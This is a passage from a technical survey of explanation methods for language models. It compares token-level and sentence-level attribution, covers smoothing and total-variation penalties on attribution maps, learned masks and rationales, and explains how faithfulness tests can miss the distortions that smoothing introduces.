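where $x_{-i,j}$ is the text without tokens $i$ and $j$, and $a$ and $b$ are the replacements. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this already means 900 million pairs, so nobody could compute it exactly for a sentence. Fortunately, a sentence is easier to delete cleanly than a word. The remaining text is usually grammatical, although a later "it" or "she" may no longer refer to anything.

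### Are sentence scores more reliable?

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed comparison of token and sentence explanations. They explained four transformer classifiers on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, mainly with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values. They computed sentence scores both by summing token scores and directly, by dropping whole sentences.

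One test was repeatability. They ran SHAP ten times on the same text and measured the overlap between the top quarter of tokens, or of sentences, from one run to the next. The table gives the difference in overlap between sentences and tokens, in percentage points, as a range over the four classifiers:

| Texts | Average number of sentences | Sentences dropped directly | Token scores summed |
|---|---|---|---|
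| Film reviews | 10 | +62 to +67 | −5 to 0 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | +25 to +65 | −2 to +13 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | +12 to +36 | −17 to +8 |

Scoring sentences directly was much more repeatable, and summing token scores instead lost most of the gain. This is probably because SHAP has fewer subsets to try when it scores sentences. A ten-sentence review has 1,024 possible subsets of sentences, and the budget for such a review was 2,068 model runs, so there was little sampling error. With hundreds of tokens, a similar budget covers only a tiny fraction of the subsets, and summing the token scores afterwards does not remove the resulting error. The smaller gains on Wikipedia articles, which have far more sentences, fit this explanation.

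Zafar and colleagues also ran two tests that compared different models. The first used two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and made nearly the same predictions, so high overlap between their explanations counted as good. With direct scoring, sentence-level explanations overlapped more than token-level ones in all eight comparisons on film reviews and medical abstracts, but less in all four on Wikipedia. The second test compared a trained classifier with one whose final layers had random weights, so low overlap counted as good. Sentences did better than tokens in ten of twelve comparisons. With integrated gradients, where sentence scores can only be sums of token scores, sentences did worse in ten of twelve.

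However, the second test favours short lists. For an eight-sentence abstract, the top quarter is two sentences. Two random rankings have no top sentence in common 54% of the time, so their median overlap is zero. For a long list of tokens, the median overlap of two random rankings is about 14%. Sentences would score about 14 points better even if all the scores were random, and their actual advantage on medical abstracts was at most 17 points. On Wikipedia, sentence rankings overlapped less than token rankings in both tests, so their good result on the second may only mean that sentence rankings varied more between any two models.

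A deletion test gave a very different picture. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scored units one after another until the prediction changed, and recorded how much of the text they had removed. With BERT and SHAP, the average shares were:

| Texts | Tokens | Sentences dropped directly | Sentences from summed token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 15% | 61% | 68% |
| Medical abstracts | 25% | 55% | 62% |
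| Wikipedia articles | 38% | 57% | 69% |

Part of the gap between tokens and sentences is unavoidable because important words were spread throughout the reviews, and deleting a sentence to remove one of them also deletes the unimportant words around it. Even a sentence score that perfectly predicted the effect of removing its sentence could do badly on this test. Comparing the two kinds of sentence score is fairer because both are tested by deleting whole sentences. Direct scoring needed less deletion in all twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, by 4 to 17 percentage points. It is therefore better to compute SHAP sentence scores directly.

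Zafar and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label film reviews as positive or negative, and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some saw no highlighting, some saw highlighted words and some saw highlighted sentences, with 10% of the text highlighted in the last two groups:

| Highlighting | Correct labels, film reviews | Correct labels, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
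| Words | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

The study describes sentence highlighting as significantly better than word highlighting, but its tests do not support this for accuracy. The p-values for sentences against words were 0.03 and 0.10, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each worker labelled 50 texts, so the thousands of labels came from only 12 to 15 people per group, but the tests treated every label as independent. On film reviews, people did best with no highlighting.

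The word highlighting may also have been worse than necessary. When the tokenizer split a word, the researchers averaged the scores of its pieces. A word in three pieces, such as "ailments", therefore got only a third of its total SHAP score, which made long or rare words less likely to be highlighted.

### Agreement between methods

Another argument for larger units is that attribution methods disagree less about them. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six methods on DistilBERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A parser divided each input into short phrases, about 15 for every 24 tokens. They counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one of the method's top tokens, rather than summing or averaging the scores within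 it.

The agreement scale runs from 0.5, when two methods select nothing in common, to 1, when they select the same things. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Random selection gave 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so on this comparison agreement exceeded chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases.

That baseline assumed four top tokens per input, but the real comparison let the number vary, and two of the methods selected about seven. Kamp and colleagues also ran a check that allows for this, in which they shuffled each method's scores among the tokens, applied the same selection rule, and compared the result with the original. Moving from tokens to phrases raised agreement with the shuffled versions by 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the method. Agreement between the real methods rose by 0.08, so most of the improvement could come from having fewer, larger units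 to select.

Some disagreements within phrases followed a pattern. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that several methods had selected. The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those gradient times input picked "the". The two methods agree at the phrase level, but they imply different predictions about the effect of masking "the" or "ships". A phrase-level map hides this difference and doesn't show which prediction is right.

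Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that agreement can serve as a proxy for faithfulness, because a result is more likely to be correct if different methods produce it. This is reasonable if the methods make independent errors, but many of them share a gradient, a baseline or a way of removing tokens. In the fraud example, "voucher" scores zero whether it is removed or replaced with a mask, so neither method shows that the sentence matters. Making the units larger also makes agreement easy to produce. If the whole text is one unit, all methods agree perfectly, but the explanation doesn't show which parts of the text matter.

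Disagreement between methods also doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, since exact Shapley values and exact removal scores gave the word "bad" opposite signs in the earlier example of divided credit.

### Averaging over blocks

Current tools for large language models often report scores for sentences because prompts are long and scoring every token takes a lot of computation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, which uses averages and is designed to follow influence through a model's written reasoning. If the third sentence of an answer depends on the first, and the first depends on the prompt, CAGE passes the influence back along that path.

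For methods that produce token scores, CAGE starts with a table of how strongly each generated token depends on every earlier token. It divides the table into blocks, one for each pair of sentences, and averages the scores in each block. It then sets negative values to zero and scales the values for each generated sentence so they add up to 1.

The scaling cancels out the length of the generated sentence but not the lengths of the earlier ones. In the example of the two-token and five-token sentences, equal totals of 0.60 would become shares of 71% and 29%. Setting negative values to zero also loses information. If the two clauses of the restaurant review were separate sentences, "The service was slow" would have a mean of −0.068 and would drop out of the explanation. Walker and Ewetz justify the rule because negative values made the chained scores unstable and removing the rule usually gave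 worse results in their tests.

Removal-based methods do not need averaging, since CAGE can replace a whole sentence with end-of-text tokens and measure the effect. Walker and Ewetz tested both kinds of method by removing prompt sentences in order of score and tracking the probability of the original output. A lower area under the resulting curve is better. With Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, a multi-step question set, CAGE scored 0.412 with averaged integrated gradients and 0.307 with direct removal. With the smaller Llama 3 3B, both scored 0.252.

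These results do not isolate the effect of averaging. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps, and the test removes sentences in the same way as the direct method. CAGE beat the same methods without the graph in all 120 main comparisons of this kind, but both sides used the same sentence scores, so this is evidence for following chains of influence rather than for averaging within blocks.

### Scoring chosen sources

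Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let the user choose the units, which they call sources. These can be tokens, sentences or paragraphs. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each attention head and computes the score of a source $s$ as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h \cdot \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\sum_{i \in s} a_h(y, i)$$

where $a_h(y,i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to token $i$ while the model writes token $y$ of the answer $Y$, and $\theta_h$ is the learned weight of that head. To learn the weights, they removed random halves of the tokens from 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and fitted $\theta$ to predict how the probability of the answer changed. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run of the model.

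AT2 accepts sentences as sources, but a sentence's score is exactly the sum of its tokens' scores, so the method cannot score a combination of tokens higher or lower than that sum. Its token scores differ from ordinary removal scores because AT2 learned its weights by removing half the tokens at once. This often removes several related words together, so "voucher" and "password" would both get some credit in the fraud example. That may be why weights learned from tokens also worked well on sentences.

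Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by removing whole sources. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell without the five highest-scored sources. They also removed random sets of sources and checked whether the sums of the remaining scores ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. AT2 did better than gradients and plain average attention on both measures, for tokens as well as sentences. It was about as good as fitting a separate linear model to each answer, which takes at least 32 extra runs each time. The linear-model method scores sentences directly, since it removes and restores them as whole units.

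### From sentences to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which combines scores for sentences and for phrases or words in one map. MExGen scores sentences by dropping them, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and leaves the others whole. It then scores the resulting mixture again.

This saves a lot of computation. For a 30-sentence article with 20 words per sentence, removing each word in turn takes 600 runs, while removing each sentence in turn takes 30. If the tool then splits three of the sentences into words, the second round covers 27 sentences and 60 words, which adds 87 runs for a total of 117. The reader still gets word scores where they are most likely to matter, and no score in the map is an average of finer scores.

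MExGen uses a sentence's grammatical structure to split it into phrases of at most about ten words. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, it splits up to three sentences, and only those with high scores relative to the rest. For question answering on short paragraphs, it splits only the top-scoring sentence.

The choice between sums and means matters again with units of mixed length, because a 25-word sentence may be ranked against a single word. In their deletion tests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked units by score per token. This suits the test, which measures how much the output changes when a given share of the text is removed. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which splits the text into spans without using grammar and gives every token in a span the same score. With up to 20% of the tokens removed, three versions of MExGen had a larger effect than PartitionSHAP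 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 on question answering, the areas under the curve were 54.9 to 57.0 for MExGen and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. PartitionSHAP had the larger effect only for Flan-UL2 on news summaries, with 33.2 compared with about 32 for MExGen.

Linguistic boundaries may not explain much of the improvement, because the methods also differ in how they compute scores. In one experiment, MExGen's modified version of LIME, which removes only a few units at a time, still did clearly better than standard LIME when both used the same units and the same number of model runs.

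Starting from sentences also means that if a sentence is scored wrongly in the first round, its words may never get their own scores. If two sentences each contain enough evidence for the output, dropping either one has no effect, and MExGen's simplest version would split neither. Versions that sometimes drop two or three sentences together can detect such pairs. A sentence can also score near zero and stay whole because one word strongly raises the output and another strongly lowers it. And since the rule selects the highest scores, it does not normally split the sentence that lowers the output most, so a map of a longer restaurant review might never show that the problem was the word "slow". MExGen lets users choose sentences to split themselves, which helps if they already suspect where to look.

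## Explanations optimised to be smooth

An attribution map can be optimised to have chosen properties, such as staying close to the raw scores and varying little between neighbouring tokens. Each property gets a loss, and an optimiser finds the map with the lowest weighted sum of these losses. Smoothing with a kernel or a set of phrase boundaries instead fixes in advance how the scores will mix.

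### Weighing closeness against smoothness

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, apply this idea to gradients. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, they look for the score vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that minimise

$$\lambda_F \sum_n \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n) \rVert^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,n'} S_{nn'} \lVert w_n - w_{n'} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{n,d,d'} \tilde{S}_{dd'}\,(w_{n,d} - w_{n,d'})^2$$

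The first term, called faithfulness, keeps each explanation close to the gradient. The robustness term penalises different explanations for similar inputs, where $S_{nn'}$ is the similarity of two inputs. The smoothness term penalises different scores for related features of the same input, such as neighbouring pixels, where $\tilde{S}_{dd'}$ measures how closely two features are related. Users set the three $\lambda$ weights, because the right balance depends on the task.

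On two ImageNet photographs, Tadesse and colleagues found that adding noise made SmoothGrad's explanations more robust but did not improve smoothness across the image, while raising $\lambda_S$ did. They compared the explanations by eye and did not repeat the comparison on text. Measurements by Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the network, since SmoothGrad reduced graininess far more for some networks than for others.

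SmoothGrad can also fail to improve robustness. One of the paper's test functions is a sum of cubes, whose gradient in each input is $3x^2$. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes this gradient to $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$. Every explanation moves away from the true gradient by the same amount, so the differences between explanations stay the same. For a sum of exponentials, the noise multiplies every score by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or 1.65 at $\sigma = 1$, so the explanations become less faithful and differ more from one another.

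In most of these tests, only the optimised explanations covered the full range of best trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. This is unsurprising because the tests scored every method on the losses that the new method minimises. Like the explanation gap, the faithfulness loss uses the gradient as the ground truth.

### One text at a time

For a single text, the robustness term disappears. Let $g_i$ be the raw score of token $i$, from a gradient or any other method, and let only adjacent tokens count as related. The smoothed map $E$ then minimises

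$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (E_i - g_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (E_{i+1} - E_i)^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $E_i$ is zero. For a token with two neighbours, this gives

$$E_i - g_i + \lambda\,(2E_i - E_{i-1} - E_{i+1}) = 0$$

An end token has only one neighbour, so for the first token the bracket is $E_1 - E_2$. Together, the equations are

$$(I + \lambda L)\,E = g$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $L$ is the Laplacian matrix of a chain. $L$ has 2 on the diagonal (1 at the two ends), −1 for each pair of adjacent tokens and 0 everywhere else.

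Away from the ends, solving these equations amounts to a convolution. The weights fall by a constant factor $r$ with each step from the centre:

$$h_k = \frac{1-r}{1+r}\, r^{|k|}, \qquad \lambda r^2 - (1 + 2\lambda)\, r + \lambda = 0, \qquad 0 < r < 1$$

At $\lambda = 2$, $r$ is 1/2, so the weights are 1/3 at the centre, 1/6 on each neighbour and 1/12 on the next tokens out, halving with each further token. The kernel has no fixed width, but the nine central weights make up 96% of the total. In general, the centre weight is $1/\sqrt{1 + 4\lambda}$, and smoothing reduces a lone spike to this fraction of its height.

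Each column of $L$ sums to zero, so the smoothed scores have the same total as the raw ones. For the restaurant review with $\lambda = 2$, that total is 0.10. "Not" still has the highest score (0.113) and "slow" the lowest (−0.105), while "bad" stays just below zero at −0.015.

This map does better than the width-3 box on both losses. Its squared distance from the raw scores is 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the box, and its squared differences between neighbours add up to 0.035, compared with 0.115. The smoothing also never erases a pattern completely, so someone who knows $\lambda$ and the exact smoothed scores can recover the raw map by multiplying them by $I + \lambda L$. A reader looking at colours cannot do this, and at $\lambda = 2$ the multiplication can magnify rounding errors up to nine times.

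### What the optimum assumes

The filter is optimal only under these two losses. They are the right ones if the raw scores contain Gaussian noise and the true scores change by small Gaussian steps from token to token. Tadesse and colleagues prove a more general version of this link, in which the gradient is a noisy observation of a hidden explanation. For one text, if the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the true steps have standard deviation $t$, the most probable true map is the one with

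$$\lambda = \frac{s^2}{t^2}$$

Choosing $\lambda = 2$ with noise of 0.10 therefore assumes that true scores typically change by only about 0.07 between neighbouring tokens. In the review, the raw score falls by 0.75 from "not" to "bad". If that drop is real, the assumption is badly wrong. If the scores have no noise, $s$ is zero and the best choice is not to smooth.

The method does not require related tokens to be neighbours. A tool could remove the link between "slow" and "but", so that the penalty applies only within each clause. The clause totals would then stay at −0.27 and 0.37 for any $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grew, the scores in each clause would approach the clause's mean, so averaging within phrases or clauses is an extreme case of the same objective. Whoever sets the links, rather than the optimiser, decides whether two tokens should have similar scores.

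### Total variation and sharp edges

With a penalty on squared differences, a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty if it happens in a single step, but only 0.1 if it is spread over ten equal steps, so the filter turns sharp edges into slopes. Total variation sums absolute differences instead, so the penalty is 1 in both cases. It penalises repeated rises and falls, but it does not penalise a sudden rise more than a gradual one.

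Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, use this penalty on text. The core of their method is the problem

$$\min_E\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (E_i - g_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |E_{i+1} - E_i|$$

The solution consists of runs of equal scores. Each run's score is the mean of its raw scores, adjusted according to the neighbouring runs. Away from the ends of the text, a run of $n$ tokens is set $2\lambda/n$ below its mean if it is higher than both neighbours, and $2\lambda/n$ above its mean if it is lower than both. A run with one lower and one higher neighbour keeps its mean.

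The table shows the results of applying both penalties to the review. With $\lambda = 0.166$, the total-variation map is about as far from the raw scores as the squared-difference map is.

| Token | Raw | Squared differences, $\lambda = 2$ | Total variation, $\lambda = 0.166$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.014 | −0.012 |
| service | 0.10 | 0.012 | −0.012 |
| was | 0.01 | −0.035 | −0.012 |
| slow | −0.40 | −0.105 | −0.068 |
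| but | 0.05 | −0.027 | 0.025 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| food | 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| was | 0.02 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| not | 0.45 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| bad | −0.30 | −0.015 | −0.052 |
| . | 0.03 | 0.000 | −0.052 |

Total variation isn't clearly better here. It separates "slow" cleanly from "but", and "not" from "bad", but it shrinks the score of "slow" more. It also merges "bad" with the full stop, because the run boundaries come from the scores rather than grammar.

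The total variation penalty works better for long runs than for single tokens. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens score 0.30 in a long text where all other scores are zero. With the same settings, total variation lowers the run to about 0.27 and keeps both edges sharp, while the squared penalty gives about 0.20 to the last token inside the run and 0.10 to the first token outside it. If only one token scores 0.30, the squared penalty leaves it at 0.10, but total variation reduces it to zero. Under total variation, a run surrounded by zeros stays above zero only if its scores add up to more than $2\lambda$.

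Niculae and Blondel built the penalty into the attention mechanism of their models, so the models themselves used the smoothed weights. With $\lambda$ set to zero, their mechanism becomes an existing one called sparsemax, so comparing the two isolates the effect of total variation. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 82.41% with the penalty and 82.39% without it. In summarising news articles from the DUC 2004 dataset, the penalty raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human summaries, from 27.69 to 28.42. The penalty did not hurt performance on these tasks, but neither accuracy nor ROUGE-1 measures whether the weights are faithful as explanations.

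They also describe the weights as more interpretable, based on examples. In one, the model correctly decides that "No one is dancing" contradicts a sentence about a concert. They single out the segment "band is playing" as meaningful. It is tidy, so it can easily look like a good explanation, but the words that contradict the claim are "the attendants are dancing".

### Learned masks for images

Total variation is also common in methods that learn a mask, which is made up of values between 0 and 1 that set how much of each part of the input to keep. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) train a second network, the explainer, to produce these masks for an image classifier whose weights stay fixed. Training is slow, but afterwards the explainer needs only one pass per image. Nearly every pixel in the masks is either fully kept or fully hidden.

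*EXP-CAM* (2025), another image method, includes a total-variation term because a penalty on mask area alone often leaves scattered speckles, which the paper describes as harder to interpret. It also adds a loss, $\lVert m - m^2 \rVert_1$, that is zero only when every mask value is 0 or 1. Total variation cannot replace this loss, because a mask with the value 0.5 everywhere has zero total variation.

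### Masks for DNA sequences

*What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to tokens. The paper proposes the method for text, but its experiments use only DNA. The classifier is a transformer that assigns each 1,500-base sequence to one of 4 superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. The tokenizer divides each sequence into about 250 tokens of six bases.

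The explainer is a small recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions and gives each token a mask value between 0 and 1 for each class. A token can't be partly removed, so the method multiplies its embedding by the mask value. A value of 0.25 makes the vector a quarter as long without changing its direction. The classifier averages its outputs over all tokens, and its prediction still favoured some classes over others when the whole sequence was masked. Berman and colleagues therefore apply the mask a second time, just before the averaging.

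They train the explainer with four loss terms, each with a weight of 1:

- **Classification:** the classifier should still give the correct label when it receives the masked sequence.
- **Entropy:** when the mask is inverted, so that it hides what it used to show, the classifier should be as uncertain as possible.
- **Area:** the mask should be small on average, with limits on how little or how much it may cover.
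- **Total variation:** neighbouring tokens should have similar mask values.

As Stalder and colleagues point out for images, a mask that shows everything would satisfy the classification and entropy terms. The area term forces the explainer to show only part of the input.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones:

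| What the classifier received | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Graded mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Highlighted segments, classified separately | 69.98% | 49.92% | 36.32% |
| Graded mask, inverted | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Rounded mask, inverted | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

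The classifier is almost as accurate with graded masks as on the whole sequence. But reading the map as a set of highlighted segments in effect rounds the mask, and rounding raises the superkingdom error from 1.6% to 23.6%. The error rises this much even though 67% of the mask values are above 0.5 and are therefore rounded up to full strength.

The lost accuracy probably comes largely from the faint tokens. The average mask value is 0.73, so the values at or below 0.5 must average at least 0.17. Shrinking an embedding may also hide less information than it seems to, because a transformer's LayerNorm rescales each token's vector and can undo much of the shrinking. A token that looks nearly blank to a reader may still pass on a lot of information, and rounding its value to zero removes that information.

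The gaps themselves might cause part of the drop, because neither the classifier nor the explainer was trained on sequences with complete gaps. To check this, Berman and colleagues extracted the highlighted segments and classified each one separately. Superkingdom accuracy was even lower, at 69.98%, which suggests that the gaps are not the main problem. However, this test also prevents the classifier from combining evidence from different segments, so the result is not conclusive.

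The highlighted segments contain useful evidence, since the classifier is much more accurate with the rounded mask than with its inverse. Some of that gap may reflect how much of the sequence each mask shows, because the inverse shows only about half as many tokens and the comparison does not include random masks of the same size. But the hidden part also contains useful evidence, since the classifier still predicts 44.85% of superkingdoms correctly from it, compared with 25% by guessing, so the highlighted segments are not the whole explanation.

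Berman and colleagues did not run their method without the total-variation term, and Stalder and colleagues report no such run for images. The DNA masks typically have about three highlighted segments, with an average length of 51 tokens, but the total-variation term may not be the only reason the masks are smooth. A recurrent network passes information from token to token, which can make its outputs smooth even without the term. The mask values also tended to be higher at certain positions in the sequence, which Berman and colleagues suggest may be due to how the data were prepared.

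The paper calls the masks much easier to interpret than the scattered scores that LIME gave for one sequence, but it does not test this with readers. The saving in computation is clearer. After almost 16 hours of training, the explainer produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes, whereas LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each taxonomic level.

### Contiguous rationales

The preference for connected segments has a longer history in text. A rationale is a selection of words that a model uses in place of the whole input. In the method of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, one network selects words and another makes a prediction from those words alone. They train the two together, with this penalty on the selection:

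$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the method selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises each selected word. The $\lambda_2$ term is total variation, which here counts the edges of the selected segments.

For beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$. Starting a new segment in the middle of a text adds two edges, which increase the penalty as much as four extra words. Filling a gap of up to three words between two selected words therefore adds less to the penalty than leaving it open. In the restaurant review, selecting "service was slow" is penalised less than selecting only "service" and "slow", even if "was" contributes nothing to the prediction. To be worth selecting, an isolated word must reduce the prediction loss five times as much as a word added to an existing segment.

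When the model predicted ratings of a beer's appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected were in sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model. This is evidence of plausibility at the sentence level, since a filler word in the right sentence counts as correct. The experiments do not isolate the effect of the continuity penalty. In a second task of retrieving similar questions, Lei and colleagues tried $\lambda_2 = 0$ among other settings but did not report its results separately. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) still describes a "short and coherent" penalty of this kind as part of the standard framework.

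*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) compares connected and scattered selections of tokens. Its method, FRESH, scores the tokens with one BERT model, selects some of them and trains a new classifier on the selection alone. It selects either the $k$ highest-scored tokens or the span of $k$ tokens with the highest total score, which is where a box-filtered map peaks. Since $k$ is 10% to 30% of the text's length, a span from a long film review can exceed 200 words.

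In Jain and colleagues' results for FRESH, across five datasets and two ways of scoring tokens, spans gave a higher F1 score than the top tokens in five of the ten comparisons, tied in two and did worse in three. These results do not support their statement that the top tokens seemed to work slightly better. The difference was never more than 0.05, so requiring one span did little harm to the new classifier's performance. The scores do not show whether the original model relied on the same span.

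FRESH guarantees that the new classifier used no words outside the selection. It does not show which of the selected words mattered.

They also showed selections from 100 texts in each of two datasets to crowd workers, with three workers per text. The workers guessed the correct label and rated how easy the selection was to read, from 1 to 5. MultiRC is a reading-comprehension dataset. Each cell gives the readability rating, with the accuracy of the workers' majority guess in brackets:

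| Selection | Film reviews, one span | Film reviews, scattered | MultiRC, one span | MultiRC, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.80 (84%) | 2.07 (65%) | 3.49 (65%) | 2.39 (58%) |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 4.17 (88%) | 2.90 (84%) | 3.63 (57%) | 2.19 (66%) |
| FRESH | 3.88 (92%) | 3.63 (87%) | 3.68 (69%) | 2.50 (65%) |

Workers rated spans as easier to read in every comparison. But on film reviews, random spans (3.80) scored almost as high as rationales chosen by people (3.82), so the ratings mostly reflect whether the words form ordinary text. Accuracy was also higher with spans in five of the six comparisons, although with 100 texts per cell, gaps of four or five points could be due to chance. The workers saw only the selected words. Keeping words connected may matter less in a tool that highlights them within the full text, because readers can see the context of an isolated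 word.

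## What smoothing hides, and tests that reveal it

Crowd workers in a study by Jain and colleagues found connected words easier to read than scattered ones, but a connected highlight can still misrepresent the model. Averaging neighbouring scores can lower a decisive token's score, cancel two strong effects with opposite signs, and give credit to tokens that the model ignored. Each error leads readers to expect the wrong result from changing a particular word, so an experiment can expose it. The usual experiments also have flaws, some of which can make a smoothed map look better than it is.

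### A decisive token fades

Take a token with a score of 1.00 in a text where every other score is zero. Two kernels of width 5 treat it very differently:

| Map | Two before | One before | Decisive token | One after | Two after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Box | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The box filter turns one spike into five equal scores, so a reader can't tell which of the five tokens mattered. The Gaussian filter keeps the peak in the right place but lowers it to 0.40, so it may no longer stand out from the rest of the text.

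Smoothing can hide a high score on a single word, such as a name. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which four attribution methods disagree about the token "eastwood". One method gives it the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and one puts it in between. A developer who suspects a sentiment model of relying on names needs to see that token's own score. Suppose that "Eastwood" scores 0.50, its neighbours score zero, and each word of "a moving and tender story", elsewhere in the review, scores 0.15. The box filter lowers the name to 0.10 and leaves the middle of the phrase at 0.15. The phrase matters more as a whole, since its scores add up to 0.75, but the developer was asking about one word. With the Gaussian filter, the name still has the highest score, at 0.20.

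### Opposite effects cancel

Negation often gives neighbouring words opposite scores. Suppose that "disappoints" alone lowers a model's output by 1.00, that "never" alone does nothing, and that the two together leave the output unchanged. Shapley values then give 0.50 to "never" and −0.50 to "disappoints". A width-3 box does this to the sentence:

| Map | The | chef | never | disappoints | anyone |
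|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Box, width 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |

Smoothing has removed the colour from the only two words that affect the model's output and left it only on two words that don't. The phrase "never disappoints" has no effect as a whole, so zero is the correct score for it, but a reader would not guess that deleting "never" lowers the output by 1.00. A triangular kernel of the same width keeps the signs of both words' scores, but it gives "chef" the same score as "never".

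### Ignored tokens gain credit

All the credit that a spike loses to smoothing goes to its neighbours. In the first table, the box filter puts 80% of the credit on the wrong tokens, and the Gaussian puts 60% there.

This matters most when the spike is near a word that an auditor is checking. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) quotes a comment that a classifier rated 85% likely to be toxic: "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people". The classifier may have reacted to "disrespectful", which would be an ordinary mistake, or to "gay", which would be a bias against comments that mention gay people. Suppose each word is one token, one of these two words scores 0.60, and all other words score zero. The width-5 box gives both words 0.12 in either case, and the only difference is that the coloured block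 starts two tokens earlier if "disrespectful" was the cause. The Gaussian gives 0.24 to the word responsible and 0.03 to the other.

Smoothing can do less harm to attributions for numbers. Ebert and colleagues found that at least 12% of the film reviews in the IMDb dataset contain a rating such as "3 / 10", which reveals the label. A "3" on its own does not make a review negative, so a model has to use the rating's tokens together, and spreading credit among them does little harm. But if the three tokens of "3 / 10" share all the credit equally, a width-5 box filter moves 40% of it onto the surrounding words.

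### Removing or keeping the top tokens

Two common tests of faithfulness work with the highest-scored tokens, $R$. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ falls when one removes $R$ from the text $X$. Sufficiency measures how well the probability holds up when one keeps nothing else. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, define them as

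$$C = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid X) - p(\hat{y} \mid X_{\setminus R})\big), \qquad S = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid X) - p(\hat{y} \mid R)\big)$$

They then rescale both by the result for an input of zeros, so that different models and tasks are easier to compare.

These tests depend only on which tokens are in $R$, so they detect smoothing only if it changes the selection. In the restaurant review, the width-3 box put "was" above "not", and removing the top token from each map would show the mistake. But when a width-5 box spreads a single spike over five tokens, removing the top five always removes the spike, so the smoothed map does about as well as the raw one. Zhao and Aletras average over five selections, from 1% to 50% of the tokens. In their medical abstracts, which average 363 tokens, even a 5% selection contains 18 tokens, enough to include three spikes that a width-5 box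 has spread over fifteen. Removing one or two tokens at a time is a better way to find out what smoothing has hidden.

The formula for comprehensiveness also treats any rise in probability as zero. Removing a word that lowers the probability, such as "bad", therefore gives the same result as removing a word with no effect. Testing for cancellation requires the signed change in output, without the maximum.

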